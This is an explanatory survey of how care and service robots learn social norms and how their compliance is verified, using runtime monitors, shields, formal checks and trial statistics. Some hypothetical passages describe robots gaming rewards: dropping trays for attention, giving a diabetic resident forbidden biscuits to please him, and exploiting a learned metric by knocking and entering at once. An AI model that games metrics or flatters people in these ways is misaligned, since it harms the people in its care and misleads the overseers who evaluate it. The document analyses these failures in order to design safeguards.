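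This work came from a project at Brown and Tufts universities, led by Malle and funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. DARPA's *Teaching Robots "Manners"* (2017) announced an algorithm that lets machines learn norms in unfamiliar situations from human data. This claim is true in a narrow sense, because each survey answer already specified the place and the action. In a real library, a robot might see someone silence a ringing phone, whisper into it and walk outside, and would have to work out which of these actions the norm requires.

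### Demonstrations of good driving

People can also show a robot what to do by steering it through a situation. The robot may copy their movements directly, which is called *behaviour cloning*, or use *inverse reinforcement learning* to look for a reward that would explain the movements. The second method can carry over to new places, because the reward may still apply where the original movements would not.

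Suppose a driver can take a robot close past a person, which is 10 m, or make a 12 m detour. The robot assumes that the cost of a route is its length, plus *w* if it passes close to the person. It also assumes that drivers usually choose the cheaper route but sometimes don't, with a probability proportional to e^(−cost). Then

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − w))

If the driver makes the detour 9 times out of 10, the best estimate of *w* is about 4.2, which means that passing close is as bad as travelling an extra 4.2 m.

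A more considerate driver, who makes the detour all ten times, teaches the robot less about how much closeness matters. The probability of ten detours is 0.62 if *w* is 5, 0.997 if it is 10 and practically 1 if it is 100, so the recordings barely distinguish the last two values. The difference matters when the only detour is 50 m longer, because the robot squeezes past if *w* is 10 and goes round if it is 100. Recordings of good conduct show the robot which of two actions the driver prefers, but it learns little from them about how bad the other one is, and nothing about actions that never came up, such as reading a stranger's letters.

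*Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (2022) is a large collection of this kind. People drove two different robots for 8.7 hours and 25 miles on 138 routes, and the dataset labels the social encounters. A network could identify the driver from the driving, so there is more than one considerate way to drive. This can cause problems for behaviour cloning. If one driver passes people on the left and another on the right, a network that averages the two will drive straight at people.

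The researchers also trained a robot on SCAND by behaviour cloning and tested it with people in two situations. Participants found it more socially compliant and safer than a conventional planner. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of trial-and-error methods, points out that SCAND does not record rewards for the robot's actions, and that no existing dataset fully supports learning social navigation by trial and error from start to finish. Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate the missing rewards, but SCAND would still lack examples of bad behaviour.

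More recent systems try to learn as much as possible from demonstrations. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a planner that learns rewards from a few expert demonstrations in a realistic simulated building, and uses the known layout of the scene to extend those rewards to obstacles. *Ratatouille* (2025) describes a robot, trained by imitation, that drove through a food court at lunchtime. It moved smoothly with the crowd and slowed down in tight spaces, but it occasionally hit people, once while trying to turn around someone. In the accompanying simulation, the researchers used only collision-free runs as demonstrations. Such runs show a robot how to avoid collisions, but they may contain few examples of what to do once it is already too close.

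### Asking about a place

A robot can ask people about norms that it has not learned by watching them. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) took a Pepper robot to ten places at Penn State University, two of each of five kinds. At each place, the robot looked around with its camera and guessed what kind of place it was, or said that it did not know. The experimenter typed in the correct answer. Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions, each about whether it was allowed to do an action there, with the actions chosen at random from a list of six. The questions took about ten seconds.

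Pepper recognised four of the five new kinds of place as new, and named four of the five familiar ones correctly. These are the permissions it learned:

| | Bathroom | Classroom | Library | Office | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk loudly | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Talk quietly | Yes | Conflicting | Conflicting | Yes | Conflicting |
| Be quiet | Yes | Conflicting | Conflicting | Conflicting | Yes |
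| Listen | Yes | Yes | Not asked | Yes | Yes |
| Watch | No | Not asked | Yes | Not asked | Yes |
| Walk | Yes | Not asked | Not asked | Yes | Not asked |

Pepper could ask at most 30 questions, and the six conflicting entries needed at least two answers each, so each of the other 18 must be based on a single answer. Yet Pepper stored those 18 with complete certainty, as [0, 0] or [1, 1]. Under the updating rule above, one "yes" with a weight of 0.1 would only have narrowed the range from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1].

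A robot that mistook a bathroom for a kitchen would treat using its camera as permitted, since "watch" means capturing images. The experimenter based the answers on earlier studies, so the trial shows that a robot can ask about norms and store the answers, but not that it learned what people at Penn State expect. It would help if the robot asked about actions it is about to take, starting with those that could do the most harm, instead of asking random questions.

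### Asking a community and testing again

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose asking the community before the robot arrives. For a robot that assists nurses, the method would go as follows:

1. Show people from the hospital pictures of its rooms and collect norms as in the earlier experiments with pictures of libraries and beaches. Add norms from interviews, training materials and hospital manuals.
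2. Store the results as a starting set, which records for each context how strongly people demand or forbid each action.
3. Give the robot imaginary tasks in text, such as taking medicine to Ms Jones's room. It proposes a series of actions, and people from the hospital correct it.
4. Revise the set and test again, first in text, then in virtual reality and finally with the real robot.

If each nurse has a 10% chance of mentioning a particular norm, there is an 88% chance that at least one nurse in a survey of 20 will mention it. The later rounds give people more chances to notice what is missing.

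The corrections can address three kinds of mistake. The robot may be wrong about where it is, lack a norm, or give a norm the wrong strength. If it enters a patient's room without announcing itself because the door is open, a nurse can explain that announcing itself is more important than getting in quickly. The robot can also point out where its teachers contradict each other and ask them what they mean, which might prompt the staff to settle the matter among themselves.

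Malle and colleagues say that the method has yet to be fully tested. In *NormGym*, telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its success rate from 44.0% to 90.7%, which supports at least one part of the method.

The strongest reason to teach robots through language is the need to teach prohibitions. In a well-run hospital, a robot will hardly ever see anyone give a patient someone else's tablets, so it has few violations or rebukes to learn from. To learn by trial and error, it would have to give somebody the wrong tablets. A nurse can explain the prohibition in one sentence, and the robot can apply it to patients and medicines it has never encountered. Virtual reality allows the robot to make the mistake safely, but someone still has to tell it that it was a mistake. Malle and colleagues expect people to teach what a robot should do more readily than what it should not, so people may need prompting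 to teach prohibitions.

### Reading people's reactions

When a robot comes too close, people lean back, slow down or look annoyed, but they rarely tell it. A robot that could recognise these reactions would get feedback without having to ask.

In *Detecting Perceived Appropriateness of a Robot's Social Positioning Behavior from Non-Verbal Cues*, Vroon, Englebienne and Evers (2019) had a robot repeatedly approach 30 people to deliver a message. They varied how close it came and how noisy the room was, tracked each person's head and upper body, and asked people what they thought of the approach. Neither distance nor noise had a measurable effect on these opinions. The researchers conclude that personal differences matter more than context in this situation, although a study of 30 people could have missed a moderate effect. A program predicted people's opinions from their movements better than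 chance when it had been trained on data from the same people. This would be useful for a family robot, but it does not show that a robot can predict a stranger's opinions.

*PARSNiP* (Zhou, Vroon and colleagues, 2025), a later dataset, deliberately includes bad robot behaviour. An operator drove a 90 cm-long robot towards or alongside 30 people on a 1.2 m-wide path. The robot blocked their way, squeezed them to one side, changed direction suddenly or accelerated. In one of the eight encounters it stood still. Participants then watched the recordings in two-second clips and rated how appropriate the robot's behaviour had been, from −3 to 3. Unlike the MANNERS-DB raters, they were judging encounters they had just experienced.

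The dataset has 922 clips, each with 360 measurements of the person's movement and 30 of the robot's. The researchers trained programs to separate clips that scored 2 or 3 from those with lower scores.

| Information the program received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Movements of the person and the robot | 63% |
| The same, plus emotion and attention predicted from movement | 68% |
| The same movements, plus emotion and attention reported by the person | 79% |

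The larger group contained at most 60% of the clips, so always guessing that group would be right up to 60% of the time. Movement alone was therefore hardly better than guessing. Reaching 79% required people to report their feelings about each clip, and Zhou and colleagues treat that figure as an upper limit on what emotion and attention could add. A robot in a corridor would have to manage with accuracy closer to 68%. It would also have to use its own camera, whereas the researchers recorded people's whole bodies with a camera on a table.

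At 68% accuracy, the program raises many false alarms if most of the robot's behaviour is fine. Suppose an hour among people is divided into 1,800 clips, and the robot bothers someone in 5% of them. If the program is equally accurate on good and bad clips, it detects 61 of the 90 bad ones but also raises 547 false alarms, so only one alarm in ten is correct.

The robot's response to an alarm therefore has to be harmless when the alarm is false. *Perceived Appropriateness* (Zhou, 2025) found that people in narrow spaces strongly preferred a misbehaving robot to move aside and stop, whatever it had done wrong. This is polite even if nobody was annoyed, but a robot that did it six hundred times an hour could not complete its deliveries. It could wait until several clips in a row indicated a problem, though it would then react more slowly.

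Individual differences also make reactions hard to interpret. Three participants in *PARSNiP* seemed uncomfortable even when the robot stood still, while another remained positive whatever it did. The robot should compare a person's reaction with how that person usually behaves near it, or it may mistake general discomfort for disapproval of a particular action.

### A robot that needs company

A robot also needs a reason to use the feedback it gets. Rolf, Crook and Steil propose giving it a need for social contact, alongside rewards for social approval. People avoid a robot that annoys them, so a robot with such a need would have an incentive to learn what annoys them. Nobody would then have to list every annoyance beforehand.

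A robot rewarded for attention may learn to get it in ways nobody wants. Suppose a care-home robot earns 1 point for every second of attention. Delivering lunch earns it 10 points, because the resident thanks it for 10 seconds, but dropping the tray earns it 120, because a nurse comes running and stays for two minutes.

If the designers count only friendly attention, the robot may learn to please people. A diabetic resident who asks for more biscuits might smile and chat for 20 seconds if he gets them and grumble for 5 seconds if he doesn't. The robot would earn 20 points for handing them over and none for refusing. The nurse who made the rule about biscuits is in another room, so her disapproval isn't counted.

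Limiting the robot's need for company to, say, ten minutes a day would help somewhat, because it would then have no reason to pester residents all afternoon. But it could still get those ten minutes by handing out biscuits.

A safer design treats people's reactions as evidence about norms instead of as reward. In the library example, a rebuke changed the robot's estimate of the norm but not its reward. A robot that learns this way gets no reward for making people smile, so it has no incentive to flatter them. However, something else must make it follow the norms it learns, such as penalties or constraints its designers attach to them.

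### Learning over months and years

A robot that keeps learning can forget what it learned earlier, and rehearsing old examples reduces this. Ayub and Wagner's Pepper robot keeps a statistical summary of each kind of place and generates artificial examples from it, instead of storing old images. It recognised four out of five familiar places, which they take as evidence that the method works, but five visits on one campus are little evidence of how it would perform on a robot that has worked for years.

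Too much memory is also a problem, because norms change. The library robot's calculation treats the norm as fixed, so after watching 1,000 people whisper, it would need to see about 229 loud talkers before the odds were even again. Sarathy and colleagues' updating rule adapts faster. With a weight of 0.1, it takes seven contrary answers to bring a belief of 0.95 below one half, and with a weight of 0.02 it takes 32.

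However, with the higher weight, seven teenagers could teach the robot overnight that shouting is permitted. A designer has to choose between a robot that is slow to notice real change and one that is easy to fool. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews methods that could help, including some that adjust gradually to shifting norms without relearning everything, and others that check a suspected norm with other members of the group.

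Robots that infer norms from a group's behaviour should not count one another as members of the group. In Oldenburg and Tan's simulated community, newcomers learned the norms from experienced agents and maintained them after those agents left. This is useful when the norm is good, but if a library starts allowing conversation and its six robots keep whispering, each robot could take the other five as evidence that the old norm still applies.

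Teachers can also be dishonest or unfair. Ayub and Wagner assume that people answer Pepper's questions correctly. Olson's objection about luck applies to any robot that believes whoever happens to be nearby. Giving staff more weight than visitors protects the robot from pranks, but not from prejudiced staff.

*Rational learners and parochial norms* proposes that people work out which groups a norm applies to from the evidence they see, rather than from a tribal bias. Suppose a guard tells off teenagers for talking but ignores adults who are just as loud. A robot that reasoned correctly from what it saw would conclude that the norm applies only to teenagers. If it then enforced the norm, it would treat teenagers as unfairly as the guard does. Unfair enforcement is harder to detect than a wrong answer, and to correct it here, someone has to tell the robot that the rule is for everyone.

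Feedback also comes mostly from people who are present, expressive and willing to complain. A resident whose illness stiffens her face may give no sign that the robot bothers her, while a talkative neighbour reacts to it fifty times a day. The robot can limit this bias by counting each person's view once, however often they express it, and by asking quiet people directly. It can also treat immediate responses differently from lasting changes to its behaviour. When someone flinches, it should back away without asking permission. But if one resident likes it to enter her bedroom without knocking, it should ask the others before doing the same in their rooms.

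## Verifying that a trained robot keeps to norms

Before a care-home robot starts work, somebody needs evidence that it will follow the norms residents and nurses have taught it. *Verification* means checking a system against a *specification*, a precise statement of required behaviour.

Suppose the robot must not enter an occupied bathroom unless someone inside calls for help. This can go wrong in three places:

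- *Specification.* The requirement itself may be wrong. A resident who has fainted can't call, so a robot that followed it perfectly would leave her on the floor.
- *Recognition.* The robot may not notice that the bathroom is occupied, for example because it mistakes the sound of the shower for the extractor fan.
- *Obedience.* The robot may detect the resident and go in anyway, because its training rewarded clean bathrooms.

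Suppose a robot notices 98% of occupied bathrooms, stays out of 99% of those it notices, and enters the rest. It then stays out of 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 97% of occupied bathrooms. Proving that it always stays out of bathrooms it knows are occupied would guarantee only 98%, because it would still enter the ones it fails to notice. Nor would the proof help a resident who has fainted in the bathroom and needs the robot to come in.

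### Getting the rule right

What is obviously reasonable to people in a given situation is very hard to write down as requirements, according to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), and engineers can't verify a system until somebody has done it. One method for doing so produces *SLEEC* requirements, which stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, divide it into five stages:

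1. Engineers list what the robot can sense and do.
2. Lawyers, ethicists, users and others choose the principles that matter, such as autonomy. For each principle they find a *proxy* that the robot can detect, such as whether the user agrees to something, and then they write rules.
3. Software checks the rules for conflicts and other faults.
4. Engineers build the rules into the robot's training and controls.
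5. Software checks whether the robot's design obeys the rules.

After a failure at any stage, the team returns to an earlier one. If they can't fix the problem, they cancel the robot, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome.

In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) describe the language for the rules, which they developed with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. Each rule specifies what the robot must do when something happens, often with a deadline. The word "unless" introduces an exception, which can have its own exceptions. In one example, a firefighting drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home. But if the temperature is above 35°C, it doesn't have to do either, because there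 is probably a fire.

In this language, the bathroom requirement could become two rules:

- *Privacy:* when DoorReached and bathroomOccupied then not EnterBathroom within 10 minutes
- *Rescue:* when HelpCalled then EnterBathroom within 1 minute

The language requires a time limit on every prohibition, so no rule can disable an action permanently. If the robot reaches the door at 8:00 and the resident calls for help at 8:02, the privacy rule keeps it out until 8:10, but the rescue rule requires it to be inside by 8:03. The rules *conflict* because no robot could obey both. A rule is *redundant* if other rules already guarantee what it requires. For example, a dressing robot had a rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, although two other rules together required it to open them within 20.

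### A robot that would not call an ambulance

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the method with ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help after a fall. Two of its rules were:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

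Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. One rule requires the robot to call by 12:03, but another forbids it to call before 12:04. A checking tool found this conflict, and Calinescu and colleagues resolve it by shortening the ban to one minute. However, after that minute, the rule no longer stops the robot from calling against the user's wishes. An exception for fires would have resolved the conflict and kept the longer ban in all other cases.

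Another tool showed that the robot could never call for help when a person was unconscious, because an unconscious person can't agree to the call. The revised rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and doesn't agree. The robot must now be able to check whether someone is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising a reply. If it mistakes a voice on the television for an unconscious person's reply, it will again delay the call.

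The bathroom requirement has the same fault. It could be changed to let the robot open the door after two unanswered knocks, but the robot would then intrude on deaf residents and on anyone in a noisy shower. Residents and staff would have to choose between these risks, or have the robot fetch a nurse.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, tested the second tool on nine projects, including ALMI, a dressing robot and a system that monitors drivers' attention. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and three engineers, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The tool then needed less than a minute per project to find the following:

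| Fault | Number found |
|---|---|
| The rules allow something they should prevent | 38 |
| Rules conflict in some situation | 20 |
| A rule is redundant | 8 |
| The rules prevent the system from doing its job | 2 |

It also raised six concerns that the rules' authors dismissed. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and arose only in very specific circumstances, so people could easily have missed it. The authors fixed most faults by adding rules.

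The people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper, and there was no comparison group, so the test doesn't show how much the tool would help others. More importantly, the tool can find missing protections only against bad behaviour that somebody has listed. It would reveal the danger to the resident who fainted only if someone had already thought of her case, or had stated that the robot must be able to help unresponsive people.

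### Proving what the robot decides

Once the rules are settled, software can sometimes prove that a robot's decisions follow them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, did this for systems in which a small symbolic program makes the decisions and lower levels handle sensing and movement. The program uses explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and ranks the available plans according to an ethical policy it has been given.

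A bathroom-cleaning robot could have three norms, in order of importance: help anyone who calls, do not intrude, and finish the cleaning. To choose between two plans, it would compare the most important norm that each would break and pick the plan whose norm ranks lower.

| Robot believes the bathroom is | Robot believes someone called | Entering breaks | Waiting breaks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
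| Occupied | Yes | Nothing, because of the exception | Help | Enter |
| Occupied | No | Do not intrude | Finish cleaning | Wait |
| Empty | No | Nothing | Finish cleaning | Enter |
| Empty | Yes | Nothing | Help | Enter |

A person can check four rows by eye. A *model checker* is a program that explores every state the decision program can reach, including every order in which events can happen. It might find, for example, that the robot checks the bathroom, stops to fetch a mop and then enters without checking again, although a resident has gone in meanwhile. Ordinary testing could easily miss this. Each additional yes-or-no belief can double the number of combinations. Twenty beliefs give about a million combinations and forty about a trillion, so engineers have to keep the decision program small or simplify the model.

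Dennis and colleagues proved that their program chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". They did not prove that those beliefs are correct, so the robot will still enter an occupied bathroom if it believes the room is empty. They also did not prove that the ethical policy is a good one.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had earlier applied a similar approach to a *governor*, a separate component that predicts the outcomes of the robot's options and removes the less ethical ones. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) explains that the governor makes these predictions by simulation. A model checker can verify how the governor chooses between the predicted outcomes, but a good choice still depends on an accurate simulation.

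Later work has extended formal verification to behaviour over time, changing surroundings and several agents at once, according to *Formal Raising* (2026). Engineers can also check a whole design against SLEEC rules. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, the designers of a version of ALMI had inadvertently made it give priority to its current task over an emergency. The tool produced a sequence of events that exposed the mistake:

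1. The robot tells the user that it is mealtime and starts fetching ingredients.
2. The user falls.
3. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the ingredients.
4. Two more minutes pass before the user agrees to a call and the robot makes it.

The call comes five minutes after the fall, but the rule allows only four. The engineers can correct the design before building anything, and existing tools can turn a verified design into code. But the proof covers a model of the robot, so it applies to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate.

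### Learned policies and planners

A learned policy has no list of beliefs and plans to check. It may turn camera images directly into movements using millions or billions of connections, none of which stands for "the bathroom is occupied". *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) warned that fully formal verification is probably unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because of learned components like these, and that systems which learn new ethical principles would be especially hard to verify. Formal methods would therefore supply only part of the evidence that a trained robot keeps to norms.

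Planners based on language models are easier to inspect because they list their intended actions in words. But they don't always follow the rules they are given. In NormAct, leading models often failed to keep out of private rooms even when the prompt stated the exact norm. The tests by Fan and colleagues showed that policies that control a robot's movements directly can also be unsafe, even when they succeed at most of their tasks.

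Success at a task and a model's ability to repeat a rule are both poor evidence that a robot follows the rule. Engineers can either test the whole system many times or put a simpler component between the model and the motors and verify that component.

### Monitors and shields

A *runtime monitor* checks a robot's behaviour against a rule while the robot works, and raises an alarm when the robot breaks the rule or is about to. A *shield* goes further and replaces a forbidden action before the robot carries it out. For the bathroom, it could work as follows:

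1. The policy proposes entering.
2. The shield looks up whether the bathroom is occupied and whether anyone has called for help.
3. If it is occupied and nobody has called, the shield replaces "enter" with "wait outside".
4. Otherwise, the robot enters.

The shield doesn't depend on how the policy selects the action "enter", so engineers can verify these few lines without understanding the neural network. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes enforcing SLEEC rules while a system runs. Calinescu and colleagues plan similar safeguards for ALMI, and note that staff could update them when emergency procedures change without fully retraining the robot.

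The shield has to detect the forbidden action in whatever form the policy outputs it. A language model's plan might include the step "hang up the towel" but leave out that the robot must open the door to do so. If a policy outputs only wheel speeds, the shield has to calculate whether the next movement would take the robot across the threshold.

When a norm forbids an action, the robot also needs an acceptable alternative. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a health-monitoring system in which a patient can withdraw consent to some of the tracking. If the patient does this during outdoor monitoring, one rule forbids the system to continue, but it cannot meet its monitoring goal if it stops, so the controller gets stuck. A robot that must stay out of a bathroom can usually wait in the corridor, but not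 if it would block a fire exit.

Above all, a shield depends on what the robot perceives. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 bathroom visits, and in 200 of them the room is occupied and nobody has called for help. If its detector misses 5% of the people inside, a perfect shield still lets the robot walk in on residents 10 times. If the detector also wrongly reports a person in 5% of the 800 visits to empty bathrooms, the robot leaves a bathroom uncleaned 40 times. A more sensitive detector would let the robot walk in on fewer residents but leave more empty bathrooms uncleaned.

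Waldner and colleagues' robot arm obeyed the law much less often when it estimated positions from camera images than when it received exact ones.

A second sensor helps if it makes different mistakes. If a contact in the door lock also misses 5% of occupied bathrooms, and its misses are independent of the detector's, both will miss the same person only 0.25% of the time. This would reduce expected intrusions from 10 to 0.5. But the misses may not be independent, because a resident with dementia may forget to lock the door and also sit too quietly for a microphone to pick up. Using the same detector for the policy and the shield gives no extra protection against that detector's mistakes.

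A shield can also make the robot's behaviour worse. If the policy has correctly learned to respond to a faint cry, but the shield's speech recogniser misses it, the shield will stop the robot from helping. A monitor that alerted a nurse whenever the policy and the shield disagreed would give the nurse a chance to notice the mistake.

### How many trials are enough

Testing the complete robot covers recognition and obedience together. Suppose it violates the bathroom norm in a share *p* of trials. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no violations in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

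(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a violation, the testers can put the violation rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If a robot encounters 20 occupied bathrooms a day, a rate of 1% would mean an intrusion every five days on average. A single violation in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

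The trials also have to resemble the conditions the robot will work in. Three hundred visits to one bathroom with the same volunteer behind the same locked door mostly repeat one test. The bound applies only to the conditions the testers sampled, which might not include an open door, a bath without running water or a resident who calls for help in Polish.

Suppose the testers list a hundred such contexts and see no violations in any of them. What they can conclude depends on how they divide the trials:

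| Trials without a violation | Total | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 in one context | 300 | 1% in that context, nothing about the others |
| 3 in each of 100 contexts | 300 | 1% on average, but 63% in any particular context |
| 300 in each of 100 contexts | 30,000 | 1% in any particular context |
| 760 in each of 100 contexts | 76,000 | 1% in all 100 contexts at once |

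In the second row, a robot that intrudes half the time on people who leave the door open has a one-in-eight chance of passing all three trials in that context. The last row needs more trials than the third because a hundred separate statements, each with a 5% chance of error, would probably include some mistakes. Lowering the allowed chance of error to 0.05% for each context raises the bound from 3/n to about 7.6/n.

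Testing a single norm with 30,000 two-minute trials takes 1,000 hours. Testers can run far more trials in simulation, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated robot and residents. For rare and serious harms, trials alone are impractical. To support a claim of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, as for industrial machine controls, a robot would have to run for about 3 million hours, or more than 340 years, without a dangerous failure.

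### When the robot keeps learning

The bound applies only to the version tested. If the robot updates its policy every night, the 300 trials from Monday are evidence about Monday's policy. A small update may leave the violation rate unchanged, but the trials can't establish this. Repeating them would take ten hours per update.

Repeated testing makes a robot more likely to pass by chance. A robot that violates a norm in 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a violation. If its developers keep making changes that don't improve it, and run 300 new trials each time, it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Developers should therefore report every attempt, not just the one the robot passed.

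A more practical approach is to let the robot learn only within fixed limits. It could learn which towels a resident prefers, while the shield and the person detector stay unchanged. Even so, the evidence can go out of date. If the robot learns to clean at seven in the morning, when the bathrooms are full of steam, the detector may miss more people than it did in the tests. According to Calinescu and colleagues, adapting to new users and settings while keeping the original formal guarantees is an unsolved problem.

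### When a learned metric is the judge

Human ratings of thousands of trials are expensive, so developers might score the trials with a learned metric such as SN26 and also train the policy to increase that score. The score then becomes unreliable as a test, because the policy can raise it by exploiting the metric's mistakes as well as by behaving better.

Suppose a policy can deal with a bathroom door in 1,000 ways. The metric scores 999 of them exactly as people would, and none of these scores more than 0.90. The other way is to knock and go straight in. People would give this 0.10, but the metric gives it 0.95 because robots that knocked in its training data always waited for an answer. A policy trained to get the highest score will therefore knock and go straight in, even though the metric's average error over all 1,000 behaviours is less than 0.001, which would look excellent in a test.

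This is called *over-optimisation*. A metric's accuracy on existing recordings does not prevent it, because training moves the policy towards behaviour that those recordings may not contain. For instance, SN26's agreement with human scores was measured on paths that no robot had produced to get a high SN26 score.

*Held-out raters* are people whose ratings the developers did not use to train the metric. They should judge new recordings of the trained policy, since rating the old ones would show only whether they agree with the original raters. The results might look like these invented figures:

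| Stage of training | Score from the metric | Average from held-out raters |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Middle | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Late | 0.93 | 0.41 |

The developers should stop at the middle stage, or add ratings of the new behaviour to the metric's training data. Either way, they have used these raters to make a decision about the policy, so they need a different group of raters for the final test.

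Held-out raters share some weaknesses with the original ones. They watch recordings in safety, and they may all be students who have never needed help in a bathroom. Field trials add the people who live with the robot and events no tester planned, such as a resident propping the door open with a laundry basket. They can also reveal effects that take weeks to appear. For example, a resident may stop taking baths because she can hear the robot waiting outside, even if she never sees it enter while she is inside.

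Field trials rarely include enough emergencies to show whether the robot would respond to a call for help, so testers have to stage them. Some evidence is too intrusive to collect, such as video of residents in the bathroom, but a sensor on the door could record when the robot went in and whether the door was locked. Staff can also ask residents privately how they feel about the robot.

### What EU law requires

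The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, makes part of this a legal duty. Point (g) of its ergonomics requirements (Annex III, section 1.1.6) covers machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that works with some autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such machinery "to respond to people adequately and appropriately", for example through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. The machinery must also communicate to operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why.

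This is narrower than a duty to follow social norms. The section as a whole is meant to reduce the discomfort, fatigue and stress "faced by the operator", meaning a person who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A resident in the bath may not count as an operator. Point (g) refers to "people" in its part on responses and to "operators" in its part on explanations, so a lawyer could argue that the part on responses also protects bystanders. Section 1.3.7, on moving parts, does not distinguish operators from other people. It requires manufacturers to take account of the psychological stress that interaction with a machine may cause, including when people merely share a space with it.

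Section 1.2.1 may be easier to apply to the bathroom. It prohibits the controls of such a machine from making it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". If the manufacturer defined that space to exclude occupied bathrooms, an inspector could check whether the robot stayed out of them. The section also forbids changes to settings or rules, including those the machine makes while learning, if they could lead to hazardous situations. A *hazard* here is a potential source of injury or damage to health, so the ban would not cover changes that only made a robot rude.

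The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use that come under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, so it probably doesn't cover a robot vacuum cleaner made for home use. It is more likely to cover a robot made for care homes.

An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They may do little to make robots follow social norms. Having a safety function is one of the main reasons for classifying AI in a machine as high-risk, and according to the amendment's introduction, AI intended solely for functions such as user assistance or convenience does not count as having one. Software that only makes a robot knock would therefore probably not have a safety function, unlike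 a detector that stops the robot from hitting people.

Annex III gives no test for whether a robot responds "adequately and appropriately". Manufacturers usually look to technical standards for such details, but the robot standards that Eide and Holt reviewed cover only physical safety. It is unclear whether any other standard provides a test. In the meantime, a manufacturer could document its rules, its trials and the opinions of the people affected, but the regulation doesn't specify what results would be good enough.
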